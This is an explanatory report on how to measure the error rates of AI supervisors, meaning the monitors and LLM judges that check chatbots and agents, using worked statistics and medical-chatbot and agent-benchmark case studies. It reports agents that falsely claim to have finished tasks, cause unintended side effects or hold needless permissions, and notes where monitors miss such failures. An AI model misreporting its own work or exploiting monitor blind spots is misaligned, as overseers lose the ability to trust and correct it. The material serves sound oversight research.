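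Reports also cover a small and unrepresentative share of failures. A review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions, and 95% of serious ones, went unreported, according to *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance*. Even for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes in a Canadian study cited in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. A participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that AI incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

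People tend to report conspicuous failures, which a supervisor is also more likely to catch, so estimates of sensitivity based on these reports are usually too high. The bias reverses if the supervisor blocks whatever it flags, because then people can see and report only the failures it missed. Reports can prove that a supervisor misses a certain kind of failure, but they cannot be used to calculate its miss rate.

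### How many known failures are enough?

A measured sensitivity of 90% is much stronger evidence if it is based on 1,000 known failures rather than ten. A confidence interval shows this difference because it is narrower for the larger sample. If researchers repeated a test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. One participant in the NIST workshops said that recording uncertainty in monitoring was "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored."

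The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an observed rate p among n items. The Wilson interval is more reliable for small samples. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Caught / known failures | Textbook 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 / 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
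| 90 / 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% |
| 900 / 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 88% to 92% |
| 20 / 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Their simulation averaged over true rates from 0% to 100%, and the textbook interval does much worse at the high rates that supervisors need. If a supervisor's true sensitivity is 99%, there is a 37% chance that it will catch every failure in a test of 100 known failures. The interval then shrinks to the single value 100%, which excludes the true sensitivity. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval is also safe, though usually wider than necessary.

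If a supervisor catches all n known failures in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound comes from the chance of catching all n failures, which is (1 − m)ⁿ if the true miss rate is m. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives approximately 3/n. For example, a supervisor that catches all of 300 known failures has a miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30.

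The same calculation shows how many known failures an operator needs to test. At 95% confidence, catching 59 out of 59 shows a sensitivity of at least 95%, and catching 299 out of 299 shows at least 99%. Allowing for one miss raises these numbers to 93 and 473. When the supervisor misses none of n failures, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.01 for 99%. At 99% confidence, showing a sensitivity of at least 95% takes 90 catches out of 90. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* prefers a formula of this kind to the rule of three because it can be used at different confidence levels.

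These guarantees cover only failures like those in the test. They also assume that the operator runs the test only once. If developers fix the supervisor after each miss and rerun it on the same failures until it catches them all, the final score is little evidence of how well it catches other failures.

### Thresholds, types and severity

When a supervisor returns a score, setting the flagging threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found a similar trade-off between language-model monitors. Those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two.

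An operator can set the threshold by cost. If reviewing a flag costs $5 and a missed failure costs $5,000, the operator should flag any item with more than a 0.1% chance of being a failure. At these costs, the supervisor in the million-output example is worth running despite its precision of 0.9%, because reviewing its flags costs about $50,000, or $560 for each failure caught. This method works only if the scores behave like probabilities, so that about 1% of the items scored at 1% are real failures.

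The threshold for flagging a run may depend on how many flags staff have time to review. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways of detecting agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. With flags limited to 10% of runs, a small statistical classifier caught 72% of these false successes (95% interval 63% to 80%), and half of its flags were correct. The best language-model judge caught 13%. The classifier's figures imply that about 7% of runs were false successes. If only one run in 10,000 were a false success, about 0.1% of the classifier's flags would be correct at the same threshold.

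However an operator chooses the threshold, the published error rates should come from examples that were not used to choose it. A threshold tuned on one set of examples will usually perform better on that set than on live traffic.

A single figure for sensitivity can also hide a low detection rate for severe failures. Suppose a supervisor catches 186 of 190 minor failures and 4 of 10 severe ones. Its overall sensitivity is 95%, but its sensitivity to severe failures is only 40%. Sensitivity can vary with the type of failure as well as its severity. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, the monitors often missed bias and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), though they raised few false alarms for either.

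Measuring a separate rate for each type of failure requires more known failures. Showing a sensitivity of at least 95% for each of ten types takes 59 known failures per type, or 590 in all. But if each of the ten results has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 40%. To be 95% confident in all ten together, the operator can require 99.5% confidence for each, which raises the number per type to 104.

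### Units, clusters and repeated runs

A supervisor's error rates depend on whether the operator counts actions, conversations or users. If a supervisor checks every action of an agent with a specificity of 99.9%, and its false flags are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one action in 9.5% of harmless conversations that contain 100 actions. After 20 such conversations, 86% of well-behaved users will have had at least one false flag. Sensitivity, however, is higher per conversation than per action. A supervisor that catches 60% of failing actions will catch at least one in 99% of conversations that contain five, again assuming independence.

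Pinterest counts views because a single post may have no viewers or a million. Dobi and colleagues note that the error rates must then be weighted by views too. If the labelling model does worse on widely seen posts, its error rate on an ordinary random sample of posts will be lower than its view-weighted error rate.

Items from the same source are not independent evidence. Suppose an operator tests a supervisor on 300 failures, ten from each of 30 conversations. The effective sample size is 300 divided by the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of items in each cluster and ρ measures how similar results are within a cluster, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 failures provide about as much evidence as 55 independent ones. Even if the supervisor caught them all, this is slightly fewer than the 59 needed to show a sensitivity of at least 95%. Bowyer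 and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for clusters gives unreliable intervals when samples are small, so it is better to plant failures in many conversations.

Running the supervisor ten times on each failure reveals unstable verdicts, but it does not make the sample ten times larger. *JudgeSense* (2026) separates random variation from the effect of wording by comparing how often a judge agrees with itself on identical instructions with how often it agrees across two equivalent wordings. Some of the disagreement that people attribute to wording may be random variation.

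An operator that runs the supervisor several times on each item must decide in advance how to combine the results. Suppose a single run flags 70% of failures and 1% of acceptable items. Flagging an item when any of three runs flags it raises sensitivity to 97% but triples the false flag rate to about 3%. Requiring at least two of the three runs to flag it gives 78% sensitivity and a false flag rate of 0.03%. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but a model often repeats the same mistake on the same item. The published rates should therefore come from testing the combined procedure that the operator will use.

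### When the reference labels are wrong

Human reviewers make mistakes, and when failures are rare, even a low error rate can ruin a measurement. Suppose a million outputs contain 100 failures, and a supervisor judges every output correctly. Human reviewers find all 100 failures but also wrongly label one in 1,000 acceptable outputs as a failure. The reference labels then contain about 1,100 "failures", of which the supervisor flags only the 100 real ones, so its measured sensitivity is about 9%.

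In this case, the errors make the supervisor look worse. But they make it look better if the reviewers make the same mistakes as the supervisor, for example because they can see its verdict and tend to agree. Reviewers should therefore work without seeing the verdict.

Using several reviewers per item also helps. Pinterest compared both single reviews and majority votes of three reviewers against labels settled by policy experts. In two policy areas, the majority vote caught about three percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did, and it wrongly labelled acceptable items as violations 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points less often. The remaining false labels would matter when real failures are very rare, so experts should confirm every apparent failure among the unflagged items.

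It is a mistake for experts to re-examine only the items on which the supervisor and the reviewer disagree, because they will overturn some of the reviewer's errors in the supervisor's favour but never see the items that both got wrong. Sending flagged items to experts while giving unflagged ones a cursory check causes a similar problem. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones overstates both sensitivity and specificity. Some items have no clear answer, and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* treats these as a separate problem. An operator who drops them without reporting it removes the hardest cases from the test.

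The labels "sensitivity" and "specificity" can also cause confusion when they are used correctly, because their meanings depend on which case counts as positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats a correct answer as the positive case and gives the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If failures were the positive case, the same judge would have 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Anyone who mixed up the two conventions would think that the judge misses 10% of failures when it misses 30%.

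### Why agreement statistics are not enough

Studies of language-model judges often report how far they agree with people. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which *Reliability without Validity* (2026) defines as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each party uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

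Kappa has an advantage over raw agreement, because a supervisor that never flags anything scores 0 instead of 99.99%. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) chose kappa on the grounds that it handles imbalanced data well. But kappa depends heavily on the base rate. The supervisor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a kappa of 0.89 on a test set that is half failures, and 0.02 on the million outputs. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that in safety evaluation, where one label often dominates, kappa may be low or unstable even when judges usually agree.

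Kappa also does not distinguish misses from false flags. On the balanced test set, a supervisor with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity would score 0.89, the same as one with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, although it would miss a tenth as many failures and raise ten times as many false flags.

For skewed data, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses alternatives to kappa such as PABAK, which doubles the raw agreement and subtracts one. PABAK fails in the opposite way to kappa, scoring the supervisor in the million-output example at 0.98 and a program that never flags anything at 0.9998.

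Agreement between several supervisors, or between runs of one supervisor, is even weaker evidence because they may all make the same errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that shared errors can increase. Evaluators need reference labels to find out how often a judge is right and in which direction it errs.

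### What a complete error statement contains

The table below shows a complete statement for an invented supervisor. It checks a customer-service agent that must not grant refunds outside company policy.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Supervisor version | Exact model, instructions, threshold, tools, data and settings on 1 September |
| Rule and positive case | "No refund outside the written policy"; a breach is the positive case |
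| Unit and coverage | One conversation; all 100,000 text chats in September, no phone calls |
| Source of known failures | 300 planted breaches, each in a different conversation and with a clean twin |
| Reference labels | Two reviewers who could not see the verdict; they disagreed on 4% of items, which an expert settled |
| Sensitivity | 285 of 300, or 95.0% (95% interval 91.9% to 96.9%) |
| Sensitivity by severity | Severe: 60 of 60 (at least 95%, with 95% confidence). Other: 225 of 240, or 93.8% (89.9% to 96.2%) |
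| Check of unflagged live items | No failures in a random 1,000, so up to about 300 misses remain possible |
| Specificity | 100 false flags among about 99,970 acceptable conversations, or 99.90% (99.88% to 99.92%) |
| Precision and base rate | 30 of 130 flags real, or 23%; base rate at least 0.03%, before any correction for misses |
| Repeated runs | One run decides; a second run changed the verdict on 2% of planted breaches |
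| Known weaknesses | All planted breaches were in English; staff chose the threshold using August data |

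## How often do supervisors err when experts check them?

In November 2025, the German patient foundation Parkinson Stiftung opened a chatbot called jAImes to the public. It answers questions about Parkinson's disease from a library of 221 documents and is instructed not to diagnose, recommend doses or change a treatment. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) ran an automated supervisor over all 2,035 conversations from 129 days of operation, then had neurologists check part of its work. The researchers found no earlier study that had monitored an unsupervised public medical chatbot conversation by conversation.

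In the team's procedure, called CARE-LLM, a model reads every conversation, people review those it flags, experts read a random sample of the rest, and the operator uses the confirmed failures to improve the chatbot. The model was Mistral Medium, a general-purpose language model that was not part of jAImes. For each conversation, it returned a rating (good, partially adequate or inadequate), a list of gaps in the document library, and a yes-or-no recommendation for human review. The chatbot's developer wrote the rubric.

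The supervisor rated 1,803 conversations good, 224 partially adequate and 8 inadequate, and it flagged 212 for review. Negative feedback from users raised that number to 224. Lange read these and passed 45 to two neurologists, who confirmed five critical events. In three of them, the user had expressed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot had not followed its emergency protocol properly. One of these users received no crisis contacts. The fourth event was false information about a clinical trial, and the fifth was an exchange that a content filter had interrupted, apparently after an attempt to manipulate the chatbot.

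The same neurologists also read 100 conversations drawn at random from those rated good. Four contained critical errors (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%), all involving medicines. In one, the chatbot inappropriately recommended memantine for Parkinson's dementia. In another, it identified a levodopa preparation as selegiline, a different drug.

The supervisor seems to have rated about 72 conversations with critical errors as good (4% of 1,803, with an interval of about 29 to 177). The review of flagged conversations confirmed five with critical errors. At face value, the supervisor's sensitivity to critical errors was therefore about 6% (5 out of 77). It would be only 15% even if the number of misses was 29, the low end of the interval.

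Lange and colleagues call the 4% a conditional false-negative rate. It is the share of "good" conversations that contained a critical error, so it does not mean that the supervisor catches 96% of critical errors. Calculating the supervisor's sensitivity also requires the number of critical errors it caught.

That comparison is rough, and Lange and colleagues warn against adding the two counts together because the two groups of conversations were reviewed differently. The neurologists read all 100 sampled conversations but only 45 of the 224 sent for review. Lange had set aside the other 179 as non-critical gaps in the chatbot's knowledge, and some may have contained drug errors like those in the sample. If 4% did, the review missed about seven, and the supervisor's sensitivity was nearer 14%. The "good" and unflagged groups also don't match exactly, since 232 conversations were rated below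 "good" but the supervisor flagged only 212.

The flags seem to have been little help in finding drug errors. Reviewers confirmed critical events in 2.2% of the conversations they received (5 of 224), compared with 4% of the "good" sample. The supervisor may have been better at identifying suicidal users, since all three confirmed cases came from the reviewed group and none from the sample. But the sample had only 100 conversations, so there could still be about 50 such cases among the 1,803.

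The supervisor ran only once, after the 129 days were over. Nobody monitored the conversations as they happened, and nobody could contact the suicidal users afterwards because users were anonymous. The review did lead the operator to introduce a stronger crisis protocol in March 2026.

The share of conversations rated good stayed between 86% and 90% from month to month. Lange and colleagues note that this does not prove stability, because a supervisor that overlooked the same drug errors every month would produce the same steady figures. They also list as limitations the small sample, the single chatbot, and the lack of any earlier validation of the supervisor on Parkinson's questions. The two neurologists read separate halves of the sample, so their rate of agreement is unknown. The developer and the foundation's president co-wrote the paper, but neither judged the conversations.

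### Questions about surgery

A supervisor at the Mayo Clinic did far better. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,285 exchanges between 112 patients and a chatbot that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from surgery. Two physicians independently classified each exchange and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. The supervisor then classified the same exchanges.

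| | Physicians: incorrect answer | Physicians: correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor flags the answer | 322 | 50 |
| Supervisor does not flag it | 35 | 878 |

The supervisor's sensitivity to incorrect answers was 90.2% (95% interval 87.1% to 93.3%), its specificity 94.6% and its precision 86.6%. Collaco and colleagues treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their paper calls the 90.2% figure specificity and the 94.6% figure sensitivity.

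Several features of the design probably helped. The supervisor judged one question and answer at a time, with excerpts from the clinic's approved guidance in its prompt. It followed the same decision tree as the physicians, checking first whether the question was within the chatbot's remit and then whether the chatbot had handled it properly. The researchers refined its instructions on 132 simulated questions and froze the instructions before the test.

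The task at Mayo was also different because an incomplete answer counted as a failure, which made failures common, at 28% of exchanges. If only 1% of answers were incorrect, a supervisor with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag mostly correct answers, and about 14% of those it flagged would be incorrect. The published results do not separate dangerous errors from minor ones, so we cannot tell from them whether this supervisor would have caught errors like the ones in jAImes that took neurologists to find.

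In half of the 50 false flags, the supervisor objected that a relevant answer was incomplete or not specific enough. In another ten, the chatbot had given generic or overcautious emergency advice. Some of these disagreements reflect the supervisor's stricter standard more than a mistake, and a clinic might welcome them. The paper reports only the number of misses, 35, although misses matter more to patients.

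The intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats all exchanges as independent even though each patient contributed about 11 on average. The supervisor and the chatbot also ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

### Why matching averages can mislead

The physicians judged that the Mayo chatbot handled 72.2% of exchanges correctly, and the supervisor put the figure at 71.1%. The two figures are close because the supervisor's errors nearly cancel out. Its 50 false flags lowered the chatbot's score and its 35 misses raised it, for a net difference of 15 exchanges in 1,285. But the supervisor and the physicians disagreed about 85 answers, or 89 counting disagreements about whether a question was within the chatbot's scope.

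A much worse supervisor could match the average exactly. If it missed 300 of the 357 incorrect answers and wrongly flagged 300 correct ones, it would also put the chatbot's score at 72.2%, but would catch only 16% of the incorrect answers.

Collaco and colleagues report that McNemar's test found no significant asymmetry between misses and false flags (p = 0.11). The test compares only the numbers of each, so a supervisor with 300 misses and 300 false flags would show no asymmetry at all. The test gives useful evidence that a supervisor is neither too lenient nor too harsh on the chatbot overall, but it cannot support a decision about the answer given to one patient.

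### Judging what agents did

An agent's record is harder to judge than a single answer because it may contain dozens of actions, screenshots and tool results. Most benchmarks for judging these records use task completion as the criterion, so a failed run in the figures below is one in which the agent did not do what the user asked. That counts as a failure only under a rule that the agent must complete its task.

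Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 records of agents operating Android phones, covering 289 tasks and 68 apps. Two to four people labelled each record and discussed any disagreement. The researchers then tested 30 judges, each combining one of six methods with one of five language models.

AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) does the same for web browsing. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on its 1,302 expert-labelled records. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reran part of the benchmark with newer models, using 292 records, about a third of them successful. It tested general-purpose language models and "decision models", which return a probability for each question without writing any text.

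Both papers treat success as the positive case. The table reverses this, using rates calculated from their published figures.

| Test and judge | Sensitivity to failed runs | Precision of flags | Successful runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone: highest accuracy (Gemini 3 Flash) | 85% | 95% | 4% |
| Phone: highest sensitivity (GPT-5-mini) | 94% | 70% | 36% |
| Phone: lowest sensitivity (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | 60% | 97% | 2% |
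| Web: Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 97% | 82% | 47% |
| Web: pplx-decider 1.2 (decision model) | 91% | 87% | 29% |
| Web: Kev-4B (small decision model) | 79% | 93% | 12% |

The most accurate judge in the phone test, at 90.9%, still passed 15% of the failed runs. The judge that caught the most failures was among the least accurate, at 78.1%, because it also flagged more than a third of the successful runs. An operator who chose by accuracy would reject that judge, even if missing a failure did far more harm than reviewing a successful run unnecessarily.

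Nearly half of the phone runs and two-thirds of the web runs had failed. If only 1% of the phone runs had failed, about 19% of the runs that the most accurate phone judge flagged as failures would be real failures.

Subramanian's figures imply that the large general-purpose models he tested, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, caught between 91% and 98% of failed runs but wrongly flagged between 35% and 65% of successful ones. They may have lacked the evidence to recognise success, since they saw no screenshots and only shortened versions of the final page and the agent's reasoning. Their scores separated the two groups better than their verdicts suggest. Opus 5.5 would score a random successful run higher than a random failed one about 93% of the time, so a different threshold could remove many of the false flags.

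### Which failures judges miss

Task success is a poor guide to whether an agent did something it should not have. Experts noted unintended side effects in 19 of the web runs. The general-purpose models had F1 scores of only 27% to 34% on these. For every side effect the best of them caught, it made about four errors, counting both misses and false flags. Kev-4B flagged none. The same judges recognised needless repetition well, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%. The sample of side effects is small, but they are closer than task success to what most supervisors must look for.

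Wang and colleagues examined the phone runs that at least four of the five methods taken from earlier benchmarks misjudged. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78 such runs, and in 71 of them the judges accepted a failed run. They often overlooked a condition in the request, such as that the car park be the nearest one, or accepted work that was only partly complete. With GPT-5-mini there were 48, and in 30 of them the judges rejected a successful run, often because they relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. Both models sometimes accepted a screen that looked right without checking the answer on it.

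Under the same instructions, changing the model can therefore shift the errors from mostly false flags to mostly misses, or the reverse. One method scored 80.1% with Qwen and 90.6% with GPT-5-mini. An operator who switches to a cheaper model may keep similar accuracy but get fewer false flags and more misses.

*BabelJudge* (2026) names two more errors that judges of agent records can make: missing a call to a nonexistent tool and missing wrong values passed to a real one. *ATBench* (2026) comes closer to testing whether judges can spot rule-breaking, because it covers whether a whole run was safe. People audited all its labels, but its runs are synthetic, so it doesn't show how well judges would do on records from a live deployment.

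### Finding the faulty step

A flag on a long run is much more useful if it shows the reviewer where to look. TRAIL, a benchmark that Deshpande and colleagues published in 2025, contains 148 agent records in which people marked the location and type of each error. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) explains that some records come from a group of cooperating research agents and others, which are much longer, come from a single coding agent. The benchmark's strictest score counts a prediction as correct only if both the location and the type are right.

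In a later test on 143 of these records, Naagarajan and Streif gave GPT-4o the name, status and attributes of every step. It came within two steps of the labelled error in 18% of the records and never picked the exact step. The records averaged about 32 steps, and a random guess in a record of that length would come within two steps about 15% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model and saw only a summary of each step, so the result shows the risk of using sparse records at least as much as the risk of relying on AI judges.

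*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a wider range of methods, from simple statistical detectors to eleven language-model judges. The best method ranked the faulty step first in 45% of 126 failed runs, compared with 12% for random guessing, so reviewers who relied on it would still start at the wrong step more often than not.

Telling whether a run had failed at all was easier for coding than for tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. Given a random failed run and a random successful one, the best method ranked the failed run as more suspicious 85% of the time on coding but only about 67% of the time on customer service. Guessing would give 50%.

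Zhao and colleagues stress that a poor score can come from a weak method or from a record that lacks the necessary evidence. A good score can be misleading too. Their benchmark also tests whether methods can find permissions that an agent does not need. In one of its six sources, the needed permission always came first in the list, so a rule based only on the order identified all 510 unnecessary permissions without error. The researchers found and published this flaw themselves, but a similar one could easily go unnoticed in a company's own test set.

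### Wording, order, style and length

A supervisor's verdict depends partly on how the operator asks the question and how the deployed system writes, when it should depend only on whether the item breaks the rule.

The rating scale can also affect a judge's accuracy. Subramanian had language models score sixteen answers to the same question, first from 1 to 6 and then from 1 to 100. On the six-point scale, 10 to 15 of the answers typically tied for the top score, and the judges scored a correct answer above an incorrect one only 51% to 68% of the time. On the 100-point scale, this rose to 72% to 91%. An operator who sets a flagging threshold on a six-point scale may find that most items get the same score.

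Other tests in his paper show a judge two answers and ask for the better one. Swapping the order of the answers changed 29% of verdicts from Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, and about 10% from GPT-5.6 without written reasoning. With reasoning, the figures were 1.4% for GPT-5.6 and 2.6% for Opus 5.5. Supervisors that judge one item at a time avoid this problem, but the reliance on the last screenshot in the phone test suggests that the position of evidence within a record can still matter.

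Style has a larger effect, and reasoning does not remove it. When an angry, fearful or sad rewrite replaced the better answer, the general-purpose models kept their verdict only 9% to 42% of the time, depending on the model and the emotion. Two models had checked the rewrites and found that nearly all kept the original's substance. Some of the reversals may be defensible, since an angry answer could reasonably count as worse service, but they would be errors for a supervisor whose rule concerns only facts.

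Adding an invented book or web reference to the worse answer changed about 30% of verdicts. This is a serious weakness in a supervisor of chatbots, because chatbots invent references even when they aren't trying to deceive it. The judges were better at noticing bad reasoning. Adding a fallacy to the better answer turned 89% to 97% of verdicts against it.

The effect of length depends on what the added text contains. Lengthening the worse answer changed at most 6% of the general-purpose models' verdicts. But in a benchmark that varies how elaborate the answers are, accuracy was lower when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, by 11 percentage points for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and by 19 points for Haiku 5.5.

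Some supervisors become less accurate on long inputs. Kev-4B chose the better answer in 78% of cases when the material ran to about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but its accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points at 8,000. GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% up to 64,000. More evidence does not always help. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% of the time with 192 blurred ones, at the same cost.

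### How often experts disagree

Before discussing the phone records, the people who labelled them agreed with one another 88.4% of the time. The best judge's accuracy of 90.9% was measured against the labels they settled on after discussion, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If the annotators erred independently and the settled labels were right, a typical annotator was correct about 94% of the time, slightly more often than the best judge. If the annotators tended to make the same mistakes, their individual accuracy was lower and the gap was smaller.

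Wang and colleagues cite 89.3% agreement between experts on whether a run succeeded, measured on part of the AgentRewardBench data. The three decision models in the table above matched the expert label in 82% to 84% of runs, so disagreement between experts accounts for some of the models' apparent errors, but probably not all.

Agreement between human raters depends heavily on the question. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people rating the same agent runs gave identical scores for the risk of the tool calls 91.5% of the time, but for helpfulness only 49.6% of the time. Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement raised the figure for helpfulness to 68.2%, but for risk only to 91.7%. When raters disagreed about risk, they nearly always differed by more than one point, so a supervisor that matches one of them will be badly wrong by the other's standard.

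Better models do not solve the problem of vague questions. In Subramanian's test on human ratings of helpfulness, every general-purpose model, from the small Haiku 5.5 to Opus 5.5 with reasoning, had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.44 with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. He first thought that inconsistent human labels prevented higher scores. Six decision models then scored slightly higher, up to 0.50, so the labels may not be the whole explanation, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

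### Where supervisors do well

Supervisors agree with experts most often when the rule is split into explicit criteria. *iPrefBench* (2026) compares a judge with human labels on 100 records of phone agents, using a list of specific requirements for each task. The judge agreed with the human labels on 95.7% of the requirements and 97.0% of the tasks. Only one person labelled each record, so the paper does not measure how often two people would agree. The planted faults in *trajectory-judge* were easy enough for a step-by-step judge with only 14 billion parameters to detect, because every step in the simulated support desk had a definite right answer.

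Collaco and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams and others in which AI judges assessed answers to community health workers' questions. The best judge matched clinicians on only four of eleven criteria, and performance also varied by language.

Giving a supervisor a correct answer to compare against can help more than using a stronger model. On a benchmark of difficult questions, Kev-4B picked the correct response 67% of the time without help and 88% of the time with a reference answer written by GPT-5.6. Jev 1.14 did worse when the wrong response was the more elaborate one, and a reference answer removed almost all of that disadvantage.

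Reference answers can reduce a supervisor's accuracy when several different responses would be acceptable. On a mixed benchmark that includes such questions, they lowered Jev's accuracy from 82% to 75%. On the benchmark's questions about following precise instructions, Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 45% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The drug errors in jAImes were factual and a neurologist could recognise them, but the supervisor still rated those conversations good. Even a capable general-purpose model can therefore miss factual errors that can be checked. An operator could test whether reference material helps by giving the supervisor the relevant drug information and rerunning it on the same 100 conversations, then on a fresh sample that neurologists have read.

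## How can the true failure rate be estimated from an imperfect supervisor?

If a supervisor flags 5% of a deployed system's outputs, the true failure rate could be well below or well above 5%. False flags raise the flag rate and missed failures lower it, and the two effects cancel exactly only by coincidence. An operator who knows the supervisor's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the failure rate from the flag rate, but the estimate is often much less certain than the flag rate itself.

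### Working back from the flag rate

Let b be the true failure rate, s the sensitivity and t the specificity. The supervisor flags a share s of the failures and a share 1 − t of the acceptable items, so the flag rate p is

p = sb + (1 − t)(1 − b)

Collecting the terms that contain b gives

p = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1)b

A system that never failed would therefore still have a flag rate of 1 − t, and each percentage point of real failures adds s + t − 1 points. Subtracting 1 − t from both sides and dividing by s + t − 1 gives

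b = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges, but with sensitivity and specificity swapped.

Suppose the flag rate is 5%, the sensitivity 90% and the specificity 97%. The failure rate is then 0.02 / 0.87, or 2.3%. In 100,000 outputs there would be about 2,300 failures. The supervisor would catch about 2,070 of them, and the other 2,930 of its 5,000 flags would be false.

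If the specificity were 96%, the estimate would be 0.01 / 0.86, or 1.2%, so a drop of one percentage point in specificity roughly halves the estimate. Sensitivity matters much less in this example. Lowering it from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

When a supervisor misses most failures, the true failure rate can be much higher than the share of items it flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimated that judges of agents handling live transactions recognised only 18% to 22% of failure patterns. If a supervisor with 20% sensitivity flags 10% of items, the true failure rate is 50% if it never raises a false flag, and 33% if its specificity is 95%.

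*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to turn a limit on the failure rate into a limit on the flag rate. With the supervisor in the first example, a failure rate below 1% corresponds to a flag rate below 0.03 + (0.87 × 0.01), or 3.87%. The measured flag rate should be clearly below this limit, because the limit is itself an estimate.

### When the flag rate is too low to correct

If the supervisor with 97% specificity flags only 2% of items, the correction gives a failure rate of −1.1%. The supervisor should flag about 3% of items even for a system that never failed. Either chance has distorted one of the measurements, or the supervisor raises fewer false flags on live items than on the calibration set, the labelled items used to measure its error rates.

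Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but that zero doesn't show that there were no failures. Doing this every month also biases the average upward, because it raises the estimates that chance made negative and leaves those it made too high.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had this problem when it corrected a judge's verdicts on language models' recommendations. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main results.

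*Catching One in Five* argues that when a supervisor flags nothing, its flag rate cannot put any limit on the failure rate without independent human data. With such data, it sometimes can. If the supervisor's sensitivity to live failures were 20%, finding no flags in 10,000 independent items would put the failure rate below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. But a supervisor that cannot detect the failures in live traffic would also flag nothing, so the operator needs labels from that traffic to tell the difference.

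### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

Lee and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected rate, the square of its standard error:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − b)²t(1 − t)/m₀ + b²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

Here n is the number of live items, and the calibration set contains m₀ acceptable items and m₁ failures. The n term reflects chance variation in the flag rate, the m₀ term uncertainty about specificity, and the m₁ term uncertainty about sensitivity. The divisor, s + t − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect supervisor and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by J² multiplies the variance by 1.3 when J is 0.87, but by 11 when J is 0.3.

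Suppose the operator in the first example has 100,000 live items and measured the specificity on 500 acceptable items and the sensitivity on 100 failures. The standard error of the estimated failure rate is 0.86 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 0.6% to 4.0%. Lee and colleagues prefer a version that adjusts for small samples by adding one success and one failure to each calibration count. That version gives an interval of 0.3% to 3.8%.

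In this example, uncertainty about specificity accounts for 98% of the estimate's variance, so running the supervisor on more live items would hardly help. Narrowing the interval to half a percentage point either side would take about 7,000 labelled acceptable items. Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern at Pinterest, where they choose the size of their labelled sets mainly to measure false flags.

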